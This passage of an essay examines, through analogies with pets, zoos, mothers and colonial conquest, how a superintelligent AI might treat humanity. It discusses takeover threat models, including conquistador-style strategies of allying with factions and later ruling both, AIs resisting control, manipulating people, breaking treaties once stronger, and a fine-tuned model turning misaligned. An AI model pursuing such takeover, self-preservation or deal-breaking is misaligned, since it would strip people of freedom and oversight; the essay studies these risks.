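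Breeders have since changed dogs in ways that harm the dogs. Bulldogs have such flat faces that many struggle to breathe, and such large heads that vets deliver most of the puppies by caesarean. Even a healthy pet has little control over its life. Its owner decides where it lives, when it goes out, whether it has puppies and often when it dies. A dog that bites someone may be put down, even if its family loves it.

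Most pet dogs seem happy, and that counts for something. But breeders spent thousands of years choosing animals that were content to live with people, so dogs' happiness is poor evidence that domestication was good for wolves or that wolves would have agreed to it.

An AI that wanted human pets could do the same to people, and it wouldn't need thousands of years. It might edit their genes or change their brains directly. The resulting people might sincerely say that they loved their lives.

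The AI might also want very few people. Families that love dogs don't try to have as many as possible, and usually have one or two. But this part of the comparison may be too gloomy. Families stop at two because dogs take up time, money and space. An AI would have far more of all three, so even a mild preference for more people might be enough for it to keep many.

A superintelligence that kept people as pets might also find something it liked better. Sony introduced a robot dog, Aibo, in 1999 for people who want some of the pleasures of a dog without the walks and vet's bills. Aibo is a poor substitute for a real dog, so it has replaced few of them. A superintelligence could make a much better substitute for a person. If it enjoyed gratitude or funny conversation, it could build something more grateful or funnier than any human. Its affection would protect people only if it cared about the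 people themselves, rather than qualities it could get elsewhere.

### Zoos, museums and a curious AI

Unlike a pet owner, a zoo keeps a few animals of each kind so that people can look at them, study them or breed them for release. Visitors need to find the animals interesting, but they don't need to love them.

In 2023, the year he founded the AI company xAI, Elon Musk argued that an AI that was curious about the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because people are an interesting part of it. He compared people to chimpanzees, saying that humans could hunt down every chimpanzee but are glad that chimpanzees exist and try to protect their habitat.

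Curiosity has one advantage over affection as a reason for sparing people, because an AI might be curious even if its developers had failed to make it kind. Achieving something difficult requires learning about the world, so curiosity plausibly helps with almost any goal. Humanity is also, as far as anyone knows, the only civilisation that has ever built an AI, so an AI that wanted to understand its own origins, or to predict how aliens might behave, would have a good reason to study people.

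Chimpanzees are not a reassuring example, however. They are endangered, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests. Being curious about an animal also often means wanting to experiment on it. Scientists who found chimpanzees fascinating kept them in laboratories for decades and infected them with human diseases.

People who are interested in a species may only want dead specimens. By the 1840s, the great auk, a large flightless seabird, was so rare that collectors would pay well for its skin. In 1844, hunters killed the last known breeding pair on an island off Iceland to supply a collector. Biologists, by contrast, wanted the California condor to survive. In 1987, they captured the last wild birds, which brought the captive population to 27. They bred the condors in zoos and released their descendants, and there are now more than 500.

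An AI that only wanted to learn about people might also need only a sample. Ten thousand people, about one in every 800,000 alive today, would be enough to keep the species going for a long time. The AI could study everyone else through books, videos and medical records, or run simulations of them. Keeping only a sample, in a shelter, would delay its industry much less than keeping everyone alive.

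Musk's supporters could answer that some of the most interesting things about people appear only in large populations. Ten thousand captives would not have a world economy, hundreds of living languages or a Premier League. A good simulation of eight billion people might need so much detail that the simulated people were conscious, which would raise the question of how the AI was treating them. This is a fair reason to think that a curious AI might keep more than a handful of people, but the AI would still have to stay interested in human civilisation for a very long time and prefer watching it to experimenting on it. The idea that aliens might pay to see a human zoo has a similar problem, because they might be happy with a small one.

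### Is a kind owner still a master?

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues that even if an AI were fond of people and treated them well, the result would be a disaster, because people would no longer be free.

His argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. In Pettit's view, you are unfree if someone dominates you, and they dominate you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in your choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person to take account of your interests as you see them. Someone can dominate you without ever interfering. A dog allowed to roam the house is still under its owner's control, because the owner could shut it in the kitchen at any moment.

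Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He accepts that AI can be useful when it asks people what they want and carries it out, like a civil servant, but thinks that people would also need to be able to stop it if they disagreed. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to limit its power.

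The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is certain never to want to harm people. He admits that this case stretches ordinary ideas about freedom to their limits. But he argues that people would still depend on the AI's will if it could harm them should it ever want to. They would be safe from domination only if the AI was incapable of wanting to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if it was wrong about people's interests.

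Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. He expects people to fail the test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and would struggle to plan while worrying about how it might react.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson made a general objection to Pettit in 2017 that is also a powerful reply here. A large enough group of your neighbours could always overpower you, and no law would protect you if the police and judges joined in. If the mere ability to interfere makes someone unfree, then nobody has ever been free. People in a decent country are protected because most of their neighbours don't want to harm them and would help to stop anyone who did. Sparrow himself relies on the power of citizens acting together, since it lets them overthrow a government.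 Freedom in practice seems to depend partly on what powerful parties are inclined to do, so an AI's motives matter to it.

Sparrow could point out that millions of neighbours would have to turn on you together, while a single AI would only have to change its mind once. That is a good reason to demand much stronger evidence of an AI's kindness than of a neighbour's. But it makes the problem partly one of reliability, which the researchers he criticises are trying to improve. He calls their work a distraction and thinks people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. People would avoid this loss of freedom if they could reliably stop superintelligence from being built, but if they couldn't, it would matter enormously whether the AI was kind. Sparrow grants that in some circumstances people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks they should see this prospect as a threat.

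He is right that even a comfortable life under such an AI would lack something important. People might live as they pleased from day to day, but they could no longer decide together to change how the world was run unless the AI agreed.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks people need a different comparison, that of a baby and its mother. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that a baby controlling its mother is the only example of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that he therefore thinks developers should give AI "maternal instincts". A few months earlier, he had compared AI to a cute tiger cub that might want to kill you when it grew up.

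Like Omohundro, Hinton expects any clever AI to try to stay alive and gain more control. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan reports that Hinton doesn't think people can keep such AIs submissive, because they could manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. Hinton would rather the AIs had the power and cared about people, though he said it wasn't clear to him how to achieve this technically.

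A mother typically cares much more about her child than an owner does about a pet. Many owners would give up their dog to keep their home, while many parents would lose their home to keep their child. Hinton wants an AI with a very large *w*. That would protect people even if the AI were impatient or racing against rivals, when slight concern might not be enough.

He also thinks the care would last. Most superintelligent mothers, he said, would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is a sensible argument. A loving mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her baby, since she can see what would happen to the baby. But by the same reasoning, an AI that mistakenly loved something that only resembled people would not want to change either.

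The difficulty is getting the instinct in the first place. In mammals, pregnancy and birth release hormones that change how the mother's brain responds to her young. Virgin female rats usually avoid newborn pups at first, and start to look after them only after several days together. In experiments from around 1970, Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt transfused blood from rats that had just given birth into virgin females, which then began to act like mothers within about a day. The instinct evolved because mothers who cared for their young left more descendants. It can still fail, as when hamsters eat their pups or human mothers in desperate circumstances abandon their babies.

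An AI lacks that machinery and the history that produced it, though this doesn't make Hinton's proposal impossible. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes, so the feeling can exist without the evolutionary benefit that explains it, but these parents still have the brains that evolution gave them. Hinton also mentioned that mothers face social pressure to care for their babies, but a lone superintelligence would not need to fear anyone who pressured it.

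Other people at the conference disliked the comparison. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax and was briefly OpenAI's interim head, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI.

Li's objection is strong because a baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get milk by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives, and its mother will take a battery out of its mouth however loudly it objects. If an AI cared about people like this, it might constantly override them for their own good, so Sparrow's complaint about kind owners applies equally to a motherly AI.

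Unlike pets, babies grow up to make their own choices, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that good carers support a child's developing agency instead of aiming for a fixed result. Rousse (2026) draws on her work in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. He worries that AI could do the reverse by making every choice for people until they lose the habit of caring about anything themselves. He suggests judging AI systems by whether they help people work out what matters to them and make commitments to one another, or do these things for them. A superintelligent AI in the role of a mother could follow this advice and still have far more power than people, however mature they became.

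An interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, and he answered "Not really." Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, has since built a very small version, in which the AI starts out as the child. One neural network, the mother, teaches another to look after simulated people who may ask for water. The child has two steps to serve each request, and would get more reward by working on its own task instead. Sometimes the water is poisoned, so the child must use the first step to replace it and the second to hand it over.

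Balogh proves that a network trained only on its own reward learns the same behaviour whichever outcomes the researcher labels as harmful, so concern for others has to come from outside that reward. If the network only marks down the value of harmful actions by some factor, a large enough reward for its own task will outweigh the concern. No reward can outweigh a veto that removes harmful actions whenever a safe one is available. In tests after the mother had gone, networks with the veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, including 270 in which the child had to avoid saying something hurtful.

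The veto works because Balogh protected it from the child's later learning. He did not test a child more capable than its mother, and he has no general result on whether the child would keep the veto if it could remove it.

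## What does colonial contact add?

Colonized peoples, unlike pets or babies, could negotiate with the more powerful party, and they did so constantly with the Europeans who arrived on their land. They learned the newcomers' languages, sold them food and furs, married them, fought beside them and signed treaties with them.

Some writers prefer the colonial comparison because it tests the hope that being able to talk with an AI would protect people from it. In her essay on ants for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Europeans could communicate with the peoples they colonized, so where those peoples still did badly, communication was not enough to protect them.

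Colonizers destroyed some peoples entirely, but most colonized peoples survived, despite mass death and the loss of land and self-government. Many of them dispute the story that they vanished. Patterson (1993), in *Indian-White Relations in Nova Scotia, 1749-61*, objects to the popular view that native people "passively fell before a European juggernaut". More than 1.6 million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs.

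### Furs and farmland in Nova Scotia

French colonists, later known as Acadians, first settled around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now eastern Canada, in 1605. The Mi'kmaq already lived there, hunting, fishing and gathering. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, report that the two peoples lived side by side for more than a century with virtually no violence, which was exceptional in colonial North America.

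The Mi'kmaq and the Acadians each had something the other wanted. The Mi'kmaq were better at trapping, and fur prices in Europe were rising fast. The Acadians could get the furs to buyers in Europe and New England, and they gave the Mi'kmaq cloth, tools and farm produce in return.

The Acadians also needed farmland, but they got it without taking the wooded valleys and uplands where the Mi'kmaq hunted. They built dykes about five feet high along the coast, with valves that let fresh water drain from the marshes and kept the sea out. The new fields were very productive. Candela and Geloso estimate that Acadian income per person in 1701 was 1.7 to 2.1 times Quebec's.

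British settlers wanted the land itself. New Englanders had called for the Acadians' removal since the 1710s, and in 1755 British forces began deporting them, sending away at least 7,000. The settlers who replaced them repeatedly ignored Mi'kmaw land claims, and officials often took the settlers' side. In the 1760s, settlers took over Mi'kmaw village sites for shipyards, lumber mills and farms, and they came to outnumber the Mi'kmaq by more than 20 to one. The British later set up reservations for the Mi'kmaq, then gradually shrank them at the request of local settlers.

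After 1755, the Mi'kmaq could still trap, trade and talk to the newcomers, but the newcomers now wanted the land more than the furs. This change was somewhat less abrupt than the date implies. The British had founded Halifax on Mi'kmaw land in 1749, and their governor offered a bounty for Mi'kmaw scalps the same year. The long peace was between the Mi'kmaq and the Acadians, and it never fully extended to the British.

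Candela and Geloso argue that the land mattered less than who paid for the fighting. They point out that wars often broke out elsewhere in North America, even though the fur trade there was more than 20 times as large.

Settlers can gain from a war that loses money overall if others pay most of the cost. Suppose a valley is worth 100 livres to settlers and seizing it costs 300. They will leave it alone if they have to pay for the war themselves, but if a king sends an army and his taxpayers cover 250, the settlers gain 50 while the war loses 200 overall. In 1665, France sent 1,200 soldiers to Quebec, which had only 3,215 colonists. The Acadians got little such help. Their parish assemblies also made decisions almost unanimously, so a few families who wanted more land couldn't easily draw everyone else into a war.

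These explanations are compatible, and evidence from one region isn't enough to tell which mattered more. The Acadians could drain marshes for farmland, so they had less to gain from a war, and they had no army to fight it for them. Like the Acadians, a single AI would have to fight its own war, but a superintelligence might be able to do so with very little effort or loss.

### Treaties and battles in the United States

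The economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) found a similar change further south. In *Raid or Trade?*, they modelled the choice between fighting over land and negotiating for it. According to The American Conservative, they reasoned that disputes were more likely to turn violent if fighting became easier, perhaps because one side had better weapons, and more likely to end in a bargain if negotiating became easier.

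According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper *Raid or Trade?*, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830. War then became the main way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change about a decade later and links it to the standing army created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers mostly had to fight for themselves or call on a local militia, so they had more reason to negotiate.

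A treaty was not necessarily a fair exchange. Wood (1992) concludes in *The elasticity of force* that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for Indian land. A count of battles therefore misses some of the coercion, because a threat could lower the price without any fighting.

The Cherokee lost their land even though they could communicate well with the society that wanted it. By 1830 they had a written constitution and a newspaper in English and Cherokee. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. But Georgians wanted the territory for farming, and prospectors had found gold there. In 1835, a small group without authority from the Cherokee government signed a treaty that gave up all the nation's land east of the Mississippi for $5 million. Most Cherokee rejected the treaty, and their principal chief protested to Congress.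 The army forced about 16,000 people west anyway, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

The government carried out the removal even though it was expensive. Candela and Geloso cite an estimate that its budgetary cost equalled 3% of American GDP in 1830.

Yudkowsky uses the example of Native Americans to show why comparative advantage doesn't protect the weaker party's land. He writes, "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

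The Nova Scotia case supports his argument, but it also suggests that he may have understated the danger. By the time British settlers arrived, much of the Acadians' improved land had gone back to forest and marsh, and the settlers didn't know how to drain it quickly. Candela and Geloso cite a historian who finds no economic growth in the region until the 1850s. So powerful newcomers can destroy a trading relationship that would have made the region richer, if the people who want the land don't bear the losses.

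### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses colonial history to ask whether an AI that started with few resources could take over. He describes three small European forces that seized large parts of the world in the early 1500s.

| | European soldiers | Local allies | Epidemic | What they took |
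|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, 1,000 in the final assault | 80,000–200,000 in the final assault | Smallpox during the war | The Aztec empire |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | Some Inca generals and their forces | Plague before he arrived, alongside a civil war | The Inca empire |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Crucial to his success | None | Ports around the Indian Ocean |

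Kokotajlo argues the Europeans' technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Many Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for local cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He thinks the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of conquering unfamiliar societies and the local rulers had none. Pizarro promised he came in peace, then ambushed the Inca emperor at their meeting and took him hostage.

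Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey you. Each victory brings allies who can help win the next. An AI might therefore take over without miraculous weapons, by advising one group of people in a conflict with another and ending up ruling both.

Historians give local people a much larger part in these conquests. Kokotajlo himself says Cortés's army was 98% native allies. A commenter under the talk, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, points out that the region's peoples were often hostile to one another and were looking for allies. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés to defeat their old enemies, the Aztecs. On this account, the conquest was partly a war among Mexico's native peoples that left the Spanish in control.

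Disease is a more serious objection. A commenter under the original post, citing several histories, argues that Old World diseases were the main reason Europeans could conquer the Americas, and mentions a belief that they killed 90–95% of the native population. According to the commenter, smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his successor, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. Africans had immunity to these diseases, and Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century.

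Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. Afonso is his best evidence that conquest didn't require an epidemic, but Afonso only set out to hold ports. He failed to take Aden in 1513, and merchants kept shipping spices through the Red Sea. None of the three cases shows a tiny force conquering a huge empire that was healthy and at peace. That may not be very reassuring if powerful AI arrives during a war or can cause the disruption itself.

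The Tlaxcalans' later history bears more directly on how an AI would treat people after a takeover. The Spanish broke the treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region, but they gave the Tlaxcalans some privileges, including exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. In many places the Spanish also left local rulers in charge because they needed their help to run the country, whereas an AI might need human allies only until it had won.

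### Conquerors who fought one another

Kokotajlo doubts that competing AIs would keep one another in check and leave humans safe, because the conquistadors fought one another too. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru, and Spain still ended up in control.

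A comment under *But why would the AI kill us* makes the same argument about colonial powers in general. It predicts that rival AIs would very probably coordinate to disempower humans, even while fighting over other things. European governments did something similar when they met in Berlin in 1884–85, without any African rulers, and agreed on rules for claiming African territory.

Rivalry between colonizers did protect some people, though. Candela and Geloso note that after American independence, Britain needed Native American fighters to help defend Canada, so it wanted to avoid conflicts between them and its settlers. Violence in Canada stayed lower than in the United States until Canada became a country in 1867. People might similarly get good terms from one AI by helping it against another, but only while their help affected the outcome.

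### How an AI would differ from colonizers

The difference that most favours humans is what the stronger side needs. Colonists had to grow food on the same fertile land that local people used. An AI could build most of what it wanted away from the Earth, and earlier estimates suggest that sparing humans would take a billionth of its eventual resources or less. In that respect an AI would be closer to the Acadians, who could drain marshes for farmland, than to the farmers who came after them. But the Acadians also wanted furs from local people, and an AI might want nothing from humans.

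Many colonizers valued local labour. In Peru, the Spanish forced Andean villages to send men to the silver mines at Potosí, where many died. Needing workers gave the Spanish a reason to keep the population alive, but also a reason to treat it brutally. An AI with capable machines would not need human labour, so it would be less likely to enslave people, but it would also lack one reason colonizers had to keep people alive rather than treat them only as obstacles.

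Disease was probably the biggest killer in the Americas, and the colonizers mostly didn't spread it deliberately. An AI wouldn't carry smallpox, so applying death rates from the Americas to AI exaggerates the danger, unless the AI releases a disease on purpose or its industry does comparable damage by accident.

Colonizers also shared moral ideas with their critics. Winter's *Conquest* recounts how the Spanish priest Bartolomé de Las Casas travelled with the conquistadors and later described their massacres in his *Short Account of the Destruction of the Indies*. He appealed to a Christian king who claimed to care about his subjects' souls. In 1542, Spain passed laws to limit the exploitation of native workers. Colonists in Peru revolted and killed the viceroy who came to enforce the laws, and the king withdrew one of the most important provisions. Criticism at home had some effect, but less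 than the profits did, and the critics there were an ocean away from the people they wanted to help. An AI that had taken over would have no home government that people could appeal to, and it might not share the moral ideas that Las Casas relied on.

Colonization was also slow. The Spanish needed about forty years to secure Peru after Pizarro arrived, and many colonized peoples had generations to learn the newcomers' laws, buy their weapons and find sympathizers among them. An AI could think and build much faster than people, so humans might have only months to respond and might be unable to correct a mistake made in the first negotiations.

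People are building AI, so they can study it and try to shape its goals before it has much power. The Aztecs had no such chance with Cortés. But an AI could begin with a detailed knowledge of human languages, governments and quarrels, whereas Cortés arrived knowing very little about Mexico. The AI might also see the people who made it as a danger, since they could make another AI.

### Would an AI rather negotiate?

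Matthew Barnett, who objected to most analogies about AI, expects a powerful AI with different goals to prefer a settlement to a war. Wars waste resources, so both sides can usually do better by agreeing to roughly what the war would have given them. He argues that rational parties fight only if they are unsure of each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep a deal, or want something they can't divide. He sees no good reason to expect these conditions between humans and AI. He still puts the chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction at around 5% if transformative AI arrives this century.

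The last condition is probably not a serious problem, because land and energy are easy to divide, but the first might be. Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor, didn't know who the Spaniards were, how their weapons worked or how many more would come. An AI could remove such doubts by showing what it could do, but a convincing demonstration might cause great damage or reveal its plans.

The biggest difficulty is trusting the AI to keep a deal as it gets stronger. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning a war, and its losses from fighting would equal 20% of everything at stake. It can expect to end up with 40%, so people could hold out for up to 60% in a deal. If its chance of winning later rises to 99.9% and its losses from fighting fall to 0.1%, it can expect 99.8% from a war. People could then hold out for no more than 0.2%, and the AI would gain by breaking the earlier agreement. The British similarly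 broke promises to the Mi'kmaq about land as settlers grew more numerous.

People might enforce the deal by keeping a way to hurt the AI, such as a device that would destroy valuable resources if the AI broke the deal. The threat would have to stay credible while the AI looked for ways to disable it.

Comparing New Zealand with Australia suggests that such leverage matters. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, written by a non-historian, argues that British colonization was catastrophic in both countries but noticeably worse in Australia. The Māori had bought firearms, built sophisticated fortifications and become useful trading partners, and they had chiefs the British could negotiate with. Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with many of these chiefs in 1840, though they gave up far more sovereignty in the English text than in the Māori one. In Australia, the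 British treated the land as if it belonged to nobody.

The colonization of Australia and New Zealand differed in more than leverage. Britain colonized New Zealand about 50 years after Australia, when its treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment and a humanitarian movement was influential at home. Even so, the Māori lost the vast majority of their land.

Even an agreement that both sides kept could leave people much worse off than they are now. A rational AI would only need to offer them slightly more than they would get by fighting, which isn't much if they would lose and all die. The same share of resources could also be worth far more later than early on. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would be more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, while a ten-thousandth of today's farmland would support only about 800,000 people at the current 0.6 hectares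 each. People would therefore need a large share of the Earth early on, when the AI would have the fewest other places to build.

A treaty made on poor terms can still be worth having. When the Mi'kmaq signed treaties with Britain in 1760 and 1761, they had little choice but to accept the terms offered. In 1999, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that those treaties gave a Mi'kmaw man, Donald Marshall Jr., the right to catch and sell fish for a moderate livelihood. The treaties still protected him after more than two centuries because the Mi'kmaq were there to claim their rights and Canada had judges willing to enforce them against their own government. People who signed a treaty with a superintelligence would also need someone to enforce it against the superintelligence.

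## Does it matter that people build AI and train it on human writing?

People make AI, whereas in the comparisons with ants, wildlife and colonies, the weaker side had no part in making the stronger one. People choose what AI learns from and which behaviour to reward, and they can test the result and scrap it if they don't like what they find.

Another difference is that the language models behind today's leading AI systems learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they pick up human concepts and possibly some human values. Humans did not learn to think from ants, which keep no records.

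Being built by people and learning from human writing are separate differences, and one can occur without the other. People built DeepMind's AlphaZero, but it learned chess by playing against itself and so learned almost nothing about them. Aliens who picked up the internet from a distance would learn a great deal from human writing, but nobody on Earth would have designed or tested them. Building AI gives people some control over what it becomes, and training it on human writing gives it a human starting point.

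### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a passage. The training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word the author wrote more likely, and repeats this over trillions of words. To predict the next line of a quarrel, a model has to learn something about how angry people behave, so it learns about people as well as grammar.

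After pretraining, a model can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well, so developers train it further to act as a helpful assistant. They give it examples of good answers to imitate. They also ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Increasingly, developers reward models for completing tasks that software can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests, regardless of whether people like the result.

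Training does not write a goal into the model directly. Ajeya Cotra points out that programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, but nobody builds modern AI that way. People control what the AI is trained on and how it is graded, but they control the goals it ends up with only indirectly.

### The case for slight kindness

Matthew Barnett expects people to shape AIs deliberately for jobs that people do now, and to inspect them and choose between them. Because the AIs would learn from human data, he expects them to share many human concepts, and he thinks hundreds of millions of people might count them as friends. He also expects customers to want AIs they can trust, progress to be gradual, and governments to tighten their oversight as the effects grow. But Barnett was describing AIs that match human intelligence or slightly exceed it. Customers and regulators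 can reward good behaviour only while they have some power over the AI, so his account is a much weaker guide to how a superintelligence would behave after a takeover.

Paul Christiano's argument applies more widely because it requires only that AI end up slightly kind. Nobody designed humans to be kind, yet they evolved to be slightly kind even to creatures that can do nothing for them. He thinks training could produce kindness in AI at least as easily. During training, being kind to people is a very good way to earn rewards. Models also imitate people, who are often kind, and everyone expects the models at least to seem kind. Human ancestors, by contrast, often gained by being unkind.

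One objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its developers want. Christiano replies that humans evolved kindness without anyone trying to make them kind. This shows that kindness can appear without a plan, but not how often it would.

Others say that human kindness is a by-product of feelings for babies and relatives, which AI lacks. Christiano answers that developers select AI for other traits, such as doing what people like, and that this selection could also have by-products. Someone who knew only that evolution favours animals with more descendants would not have predicted that people would pay to treat an injured hedgehog.

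A more technical version rests on the small size of the genome. The genome can't hold detailed instructions about whom to care for and when, so on this view evolution gave people crude feelings that also extended to outsiders. An AI's billions of parameters might have room for more exact rules. But Christiano says people can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, and they still care a little about all of them. AI training is imperfect too, and he has seen no good argument that only the imperfections of human evolution lead to kindness.

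Kindness might instead come from moral norms that societies built up over generations, a process with no equivalent among AIs. Christiano replies that people extend these norms to creatures that took no part in making them. A commenter in the same debate thinks the process matters more than this reply suggests. The commenter argues that people learned to care well for one another because those who received clumsy care complained and had enough power to make others listen. An AI would get much less correction, so the commenter expects it to care about people roughly as people care about animals or cultures. Human raters do correct AI during training, and models learn from what past complainers wrote, but the correction would stop once the AI no longer needed to listen.

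Some people also think an AI would be very unlikely to end up kind, because kindness is only one of a practically endless number of possible goals. Christiano thinks minds have many separate motives, and each is another chance for a mind to be a little kind. A trace of kindness also takes so few resources that training would hardly select against it.

### Ice cream and other stand-ins

Yudkowsky's list of accidents behind human kindness includes alliances, empathy, religion and limited intelligence. Early humans weren't clever enough to keep explicit track of who had done them favours and who was related to whom, so they relied on feelings. An AI could track all of this perfectly and help exactly when doing so benefited it, so it would not need a general fondness for anyone.

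He also expects training to give AIs distorted versions of the goals developers intended. Evolution favoured people who ate nourishing food, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat rather than a wish to be well nourished. Once people could make almost any food they liked, they made ice cream. Evolution also gave them sexual desire rather than a wish for as many descendants as possible, and they invented condoms. An AI that developers rewarded for pleasing people might similarly end up wanting something that usually accompanied pleasing them, such as messages of thanks. With enough power, it could write those messages itself and would no longer need people.

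A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research thinks that even if an AI that had taken over kept some goal to do with humans, crude simulated humans who praised it around the clock would almost always satisfy that goal.

Christiano finds it odd that Yudkowsky explains why human kindness lasted into the modern world, then assumes that similar causes would leave an AI with only a substitute for it, as ice cream is for the foods humans evolved to eat. Human history contains both outcomes. Many people moved from fruit to sweets because they like sweetness, but people's affection for friends has mostly stayed attached to actual friends. So we can't tell from human history which would happen to an AI's concern for people.

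Soares and Yudkowsky also disagree with Christiano about what goals an AI would have if its training failed. They tend to expect goals almost unrelated to the ones its developers wanted, while he tends to expect an inaccurate version of those goals, which would probably still involve people. An AI with nearly the right goals would be more likely to keep people alive, but also more likely to change them to fit its inaccurate idea of what they should be.

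The commenter on Greenblatt's notes reasons that training good enough to make an AI really care about people would probably have prevented a takeover, so the AIs that do take over will mostly be ones whose training went badly. The commenter therefore gives only about a 1% chance that such an AI would spare people because of preferences it got from training. The reasoning is sound, but 1% seems too low, because an AI that cares slightly about people could still take over and might then spare them.

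### Training a mind that keeps getting smarter

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution mostly shaped humans before they were clever enough to calculate when kindness would benefit them. If it had kept shaping them as strongly afterwards, it would have favoured people who were kind only when they gained by it. Developers keep training AI as it gets smarter, so they might remove the kind of kindness that evolution left in humans.

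On reflection, Christiano thinks an AI would lose its kindness only if kindness put it at a disadvantage in training. A model that answers customers' questions loses little by being kind to them. But he agrees that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability. Beating rivals in business or war could be such a task, so whether an AI stays kind depends a lot on the jobs people give it.

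Selection could also continue after people stopped training AI. Another commenter imagines AIs building further AIs, some of which care about people slightly more than others. Those best at seizing resources would spread, and tiny amounts of caring would be especially likely to disappear. This would not happen if the AIs agreed to stop competing, or if one got so far ahead that it had no competitors. A patient AI might also preserve its kindness by waiting to act on it until it was secure, but people might not survive the wait.

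Greenblatt suggests that AI might care about people in ways they would hate. Because humans are so prominent in training, an AI could form preferences about them that nobody intended. For example, an AI that learned to please people might want people who were very easy to please. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to be a large cause of death, because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans who happened to be alive. But the same reflection could also weaken a specific wish to be kind to those humans.

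### Human writing records cruelty too

Human writing contains sermons on mercy and stories of animal rescue, but also slave dealers' ledgers and advice on fitting more hens into a shed. One participant in the debate about AI niceness says that a newly pretrained model can, depending on the prompt, imitate about as wide a range of kindness as the internet and books contain. Training for helpfulness seems to shift it towards kindness, while training for other goals might shift it towards seeking power.

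*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers a more hopeful comparison, between humanity and a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. It suggests that people wouldn't want the octopuses to die out or suffer if protecting them took almost no resources and carried no risk. It adds that pretraining on human data might give an AI a similar attitude to humanity.

The octopuses are better stand-ins for people than ants are, because they have a society to lose and the comparison accounts for how little people would give up by sparing them. But the comparison relies on what people imagine they would do. When people have met weaker civilisations, they have often conquered them, though sparing them would have meant giving up land the conquerors wanted.

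The commenter who complained about humanity's bad record asks why AIs that learned from human data would do any better. Another commenter expects such AIs to value humans in the abstract, but perhaps not particular individuals. The post's author accepts that a stingy enough AI could let every living person die and later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

A model can learn about cruelty without learning to approve of it. Much of what people have written about slavery condemns it, and a model learns from both slave owners and abolitionists. How the finished AI would treat people depends on which group it resembles more.

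### How a narrow lesson can change a model's character

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a view, held by some researchers, that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Since 2025, experiments have shown that a small amount of further training, or fine-tuning, can bring out a much nastier character.

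Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer, since a selected set can exaggerate the effect. The misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a computer security course. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so the difference apparently came from what it implied about its author.

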